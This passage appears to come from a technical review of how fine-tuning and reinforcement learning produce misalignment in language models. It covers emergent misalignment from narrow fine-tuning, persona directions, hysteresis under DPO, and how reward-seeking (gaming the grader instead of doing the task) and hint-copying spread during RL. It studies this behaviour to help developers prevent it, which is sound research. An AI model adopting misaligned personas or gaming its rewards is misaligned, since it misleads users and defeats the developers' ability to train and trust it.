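Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested whether the transition was robust by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 questions about money, each with a risky answer and a safe one. Some runs went from risky answers to safe ones and back, while others started and ended with safe answers. Rao and colleagues used both a single rank-1 adapter, as in the earlier work, and larger adapters throughout the network.

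In a reproduction of emergent misalignment, misalignment rose soon after training on risky answers began. At first, only about 40 safe examples seemed to remove most of it, and a second round of risky training failed to bring it back. This looked like hysteresis, because the same risky data had different effects depending on the model's earlier training.

The safe answers, however, were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the apparent resistance disappeared, and they could misalign the realigned model again. This result undermines the claim of a quick and lasting recovery, but not the original finding that narrow fine-tuning can cause broad misalignment, and Rao and colleagues do not claim otherwise.

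Rao and colleagues also looked for the turn in the weights. The cosine measure spiked near step 200 in the first round of risky training but not in the later rounds, even though the model's behaviour changed again. It oscillated throughout training, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The gradient norm had no clear peak apart from one near step 200 that they considered spurious. They concluded that neither quantity reliably indicates when misalignment begins.

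This is good evidence against using the spike as a general alarm, but weaker evidence that the original transition was an artefact. The published comparison pairs a spike from a single-adapter run with misalignment scores from runs with the larger adapters, so the spike could still accompany a behavioural change under the exact conditions that Turner and colleagues studied. The comparison also uses one base model and behavioural evaluations from only every 25th checkpoint. To settle the question, someone would have to repeat the first round with many random seeds and measure both the spike and misalignment in the same runs.

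### Formed or amplified

In the solvable models, specialization creates something new because identical units take on different roles. Most evidence on emergent misalignment suggests instead that fine-tuning strengthens something the model already contains. Pretraining on human text teaches a model to imitate many kinds of writer, including malicious ones, and fine-tuning might make a malicious *persona* more prominent. A rival explanation is that fine-tuning weakens the effects of earlier safety training.

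Drake and Eberstadt compared the two explanations in Qwen2.5 models. They found a persona direction by subtracting the model's average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned answers. Fine-tuning moved the activations a long way in the direction expected from erosion whether or not the model became broadly misaligned, whereas movement along the persona direction was specific to misalignment. The two directions were almost perpendicular, and the persona direction was already present before fine-tuning.

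Adding the direction to the activations of a different model with the same pretraining made 2.8 percent of its answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1 percent for random directions. Removing it from the activations of a model trained on openly harmful advice reduced the rate from 21 to 10 percent. The direction is therefore one cause of the misalignment, although about half of the misalignment remained without it.

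*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that the behaviour comes partly from the original model. Some questions draw more misaligned answers than others, and the model's activations on those questions before any narrow fine-tuning could be used to predict which would get worse answers. This worked with activations from both the pretrained model and the version trained as an assistant. These advance predictions did not come from a stability calculation.

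Whether fine-tuning amplifies the persona depends on the method as well as the data. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code and found that 3.4 percent of its answers were misaligned after LoRA, but only 0.3 percent after full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. LoRA moved the activations toward the persona, while full fine-tuning moved them slightly away. Their explanation is that amplifying the persona is an easy way to lower the loss when a method can make only limited changes, whereas full fine-tuning can change the model enough to learn the insecure code without doing so.

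### Which symmetry and which parameter

A pitchfork bifurcation requires two equivalent outcomes, and aligned and misaligned behaviour are not equivalent. A rank-1 adapter has an exact symmetry, since reversing the signs of both vectors a and b leaves their product unchanged. But breaking this symmetry only selects between two descriptions of the same model, and the random initialization of a makes that selection before training begins.

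A better one-variable picture of fine-tuning is the pitchfork equation with a bias:

dx/dt = h + μx − x³

Here x is the strength of the persona, with negative values for aligned behaviour, and h is the push from the data. If μ = −1, the model has one stable state for each h. This state is near x = 0.1 when h = 0.1 and near x = 0.68 when h = 1, and a gradual change in the data never causes a jump. If μ = +1, there are two stable states as long as h is between −0.385 and +0.385. A model in the aligned state stays there until h exceeds 0.385, then jumps to the misaligned state. It returns only when h falls below −0.385.

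To tell these two cases apart, a researcher could test for hysteresis by using the share of harmful examples in the data as the control parameter, raising it in small steps, letting the model settle at each step, and then lowering it again. Rao and colleagues' cycles cannot distinguish the cases, because the team replaced all the risky answers with safe ones at once. In the equation, this corresponds to switching h from +1 to −1, which returns the model to the aligned side whether μ is positive or negative.

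Miles Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) measured this parameter in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by training GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect examples. According to Drake and Eberstadt, misalignment appeared with about 25 percent incorrect health advice but only with about 75 percent incorrect code. Wang and colleagues found these values by trying different mixtures rather than by calculating where the aligned state would become unstable.

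Drake and Eberstadt came closer to a calculation by measuring how much the persona direction affects the training loss. Their measurement correctly ranked four harmful datasets by how much misalignment each caused under full fine-tuning. A random ranking would be correct one time in 24, so this result is suggestive. However, the measurement uses the fully fine-tuned model, so it cannot be used to forecast when misalignment will begin in a run that has not yet happened.

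One of their results also counts against any theory with a single variable. When they pushed a model's activations away from the persona while training it on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 24 to about 50 percent. This happened with three different random seeds, while pushing in random directions caused no increase. If x were the only variable that mattered, misalignment should have fallen. The training evidently produced the same behaviour by another route, which a Hessian restricted to the persona direction would not have revealed.

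Zhang and colleagues tried another way to find a second stable outcome. They varied the learning-rate schedule to look for a solution that fitted the narrow data equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. This result doesn't support the idea that small differences during training determine whether a model reaches a narrow solution or a broad one, though it doesn't rule out two stable states.

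### Preference tuning and hysteresis

In preference tuning, the researcher can vary a control parameter directly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one of which people prefer. For each pair, it minimizes

−log σ(βΔ)

where σ is the logistic function and Δ measures how much more the model favours the preferred answer than a fixed reference model does. This β is a setting of the method, not the precision of a mixture component.

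In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) trained three models with about seven billion parameters each at 13 values of β, starting from a fresh copy every time. Each ability was tested with a few fixed questions by comparing the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers. A positive margin means the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. Qwen-1.5-7B changed smoothly with β, and LLaMA-2-7B did poorly on logic throughout. Mistral-7B gave the irregular results in the table.

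| β | Average logic margin of Mistral-7B |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.65 |
| 0.006 | −0.23 |
| 0.008 | +0.16 |
| 0.009 | −0.06 |
| 0.010 | +0.04 |
| 0.012 | +0.15 |
| 0.015 | −0.04 |
| 0.020 | −0.02 |
| 0.050 | −0.44 |
| 0.100 | −0.38 |

The changes of sign are too small to establish Pollanen's interpretation that the positive values mark a narrow region where reasoning appears and outside which it suddenly collapses. Over five random seeds at β = 0.006, the variance of the margin was 0.016, a standard deviation of about 0.13. The margins for β between 0.008 and 0.020 could differ by that much through chance alone. In a separate set of five runs at β = 0.01, the average margin was +0.29, far above the +0.04 in the table.

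The average also combines only three questions. At β = 0.01, Mistral scored +2.38 on one syllogism, −0.62 on another and −1.62 on a question about ordering. An average of zero has no special meaning when the scores differ this much, so the sign of the average is a poor order parameter. The model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was highest at β = 0.02, where the logic margin was slightly negative. The evidence supports a broad rise and fall in the logic margin better than it supports a sharp transition.

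Pollanen also tested for hysteresis. One group of models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01, and a second trained for 200 steps at β = 0.02 and then for another 200 at 0.01. Although both groups ended at the same β, the average logic margin was +0.29 in the first and −0.12 in the second. With five seeds in each group, a paired t-test gave p = 0.032. A rank test, which makes fewer assumptions, gave p = 0.0625, the lowest value possible with five pairs.

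The second group trained for twice as long, so the extra training could explain the difference. A third group trained for 400 steps at β = 0.01 would have separated the effect of longer training from the effect of the order of the settings. Even if the order does matter, 200 steps at the final setting may be too few for the model to settle.

The role of β makes the extra training a more plausible cause. A higher β usually keeps the model closer to the reference model, although Pollanen describes it as stronger pressure to follow the preferences. DPO's gradient on a preference pair nearly vanishes once βΔ reaches about 5. That threshold is Δ = 50 for β = 0.1 and Δ = 500 for β = 0.01, so a lower β lets the model move further. In the second group, the final 200 steps therefore allowed the model to move further from the reference model than the first 200 had. Pollanen does not claim a mechanism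 or critical exponents, and did not compute a critical β in advance.

### How traits spread in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning lets a model produce its own answers and makes the rewarded ones more likely. Traits that nobody intended to reward can spread too, if they often occur in rewarded answers. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that depends only on the text of a prompt and its answer, the change in the trait's average level over one update is

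ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before. Suppose that 20 percent of answers show the trait, and an update multiplies their probability by 1.2 and the probability of the others by 0.95. The covariance of s and ω is 0.04, so the share of answers showing the trait rises to 24 percent.

The equation is exact, but ω is known only after the update, so Soubki and colleagues present it as a way to account for changes rather than forecast them. A forecast would also need a rule for how the covariance changes as training continues.

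Their main experiment nevertheless contains something like a threshold. They trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic with four options, and each question came with a hint that another person had suggested a certain answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The share of correct hints ranged from 10 to 90 percent across training runs. The researchers then tested how much wrong hints changed the model's answers. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint, while wrong hints had almost no effect on models trained with hints that were right 10 or 25 percent of the time.

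A short calculation that is not in the published analysis suggests where the threshold should be. If the hints are correct in a fraction q of cases, and the model would be correct in a fraction c if it ignored them, always copying the hint earns more reward only when q > c. The threshold is q = 0.25 for a model that guesses among four options, and higher for a better model. The results are consistent with this, but they do not locate the threshold, because the experiments covered only five values of q and none between 0.25 and 0.5. The threshold may also move during training, because c rises as the model learns arithmetic.

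When q passes c, the state in which the model never copies becomes unstable and the state in which it always copies becomes stable. The two states never meet, unlike the branches of a pitchfork bifurcation, and the transition breaks no symmetry. Copying dies out below the threshold and, if training lasts long enough, takes over above it. The final level of the trait can therefore change sharply at q = c even though the trait spreads gradually over training steps.

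A gradual spread can also look sudden. In simple policy-gradient training, a model receives rewards for a trait only as often as it displays the trait. If p is the probability of a rare trait and A is its advantage in reward, then roughly

dp/dt = Ap²

With A = 1 and a starting value of 0.001, p takes 900 units of time to reach 0.01 and only 90 more to reach 0.1. The wait is roughly inversely proportional to the starting value, as it is at a saddle without curvature, and a trait with p = 0 never spreads. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this kind of behaviour "rich-get-richer" and uses it to study how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects the result.

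The same reasoning applies to *reward-seeking*, in which a model works out what the grader will reward instead of just doing the task. Reward-seeking can succeed in many training environments, unlike a habit that suits only one. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more or less common. The aim is to find the pressures that make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address the cause. The decomposition does not by itself imply a threshold, because the pressures could either change smoothly or reverse at some point.

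In a mathematical toy model, *Physics of RL* finds a boundary between conditions where reward-seeking dominates by the end of training and conditions where it does not. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more diverse the training must be for it to dominate. The boundary is nearly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales.

The growth equation shows how such a line can arise. Suppose that reward-seeking starts with probability p₀ and earns the same advantage in each of N environments, while each environment also has its own useful habit with starting probability r₀. If every environment gets the same amount of training, reward-seeking grows N times as fast as it would in one environment, and takes off after a time of about 1/(NAp₀). A local habit takes off after about 1/(Ar₀). Reward-seeking comes first if

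N > r₀/p₀

If local habits start at 1 in 100 and reward-seeking at 1 in 10,000, the critical number of environments is about 100. Making reward-seeking ten times rarer raises that number to 1,000. Dividing a fixed amount of training among the environments slows both processes by the same factor, so the critical number doesn't change.

This critical value can be computed before training, but only from quantities that are hard to measure in a language model. Seeing a one-in-a-million trait even once takes a million sampled answers on average, and a grader has to recognize it. Real environments are also not independent, so a habit learned in one coding task may transfer to the next, which would reduce the advantage of reward-seeking over that habit.
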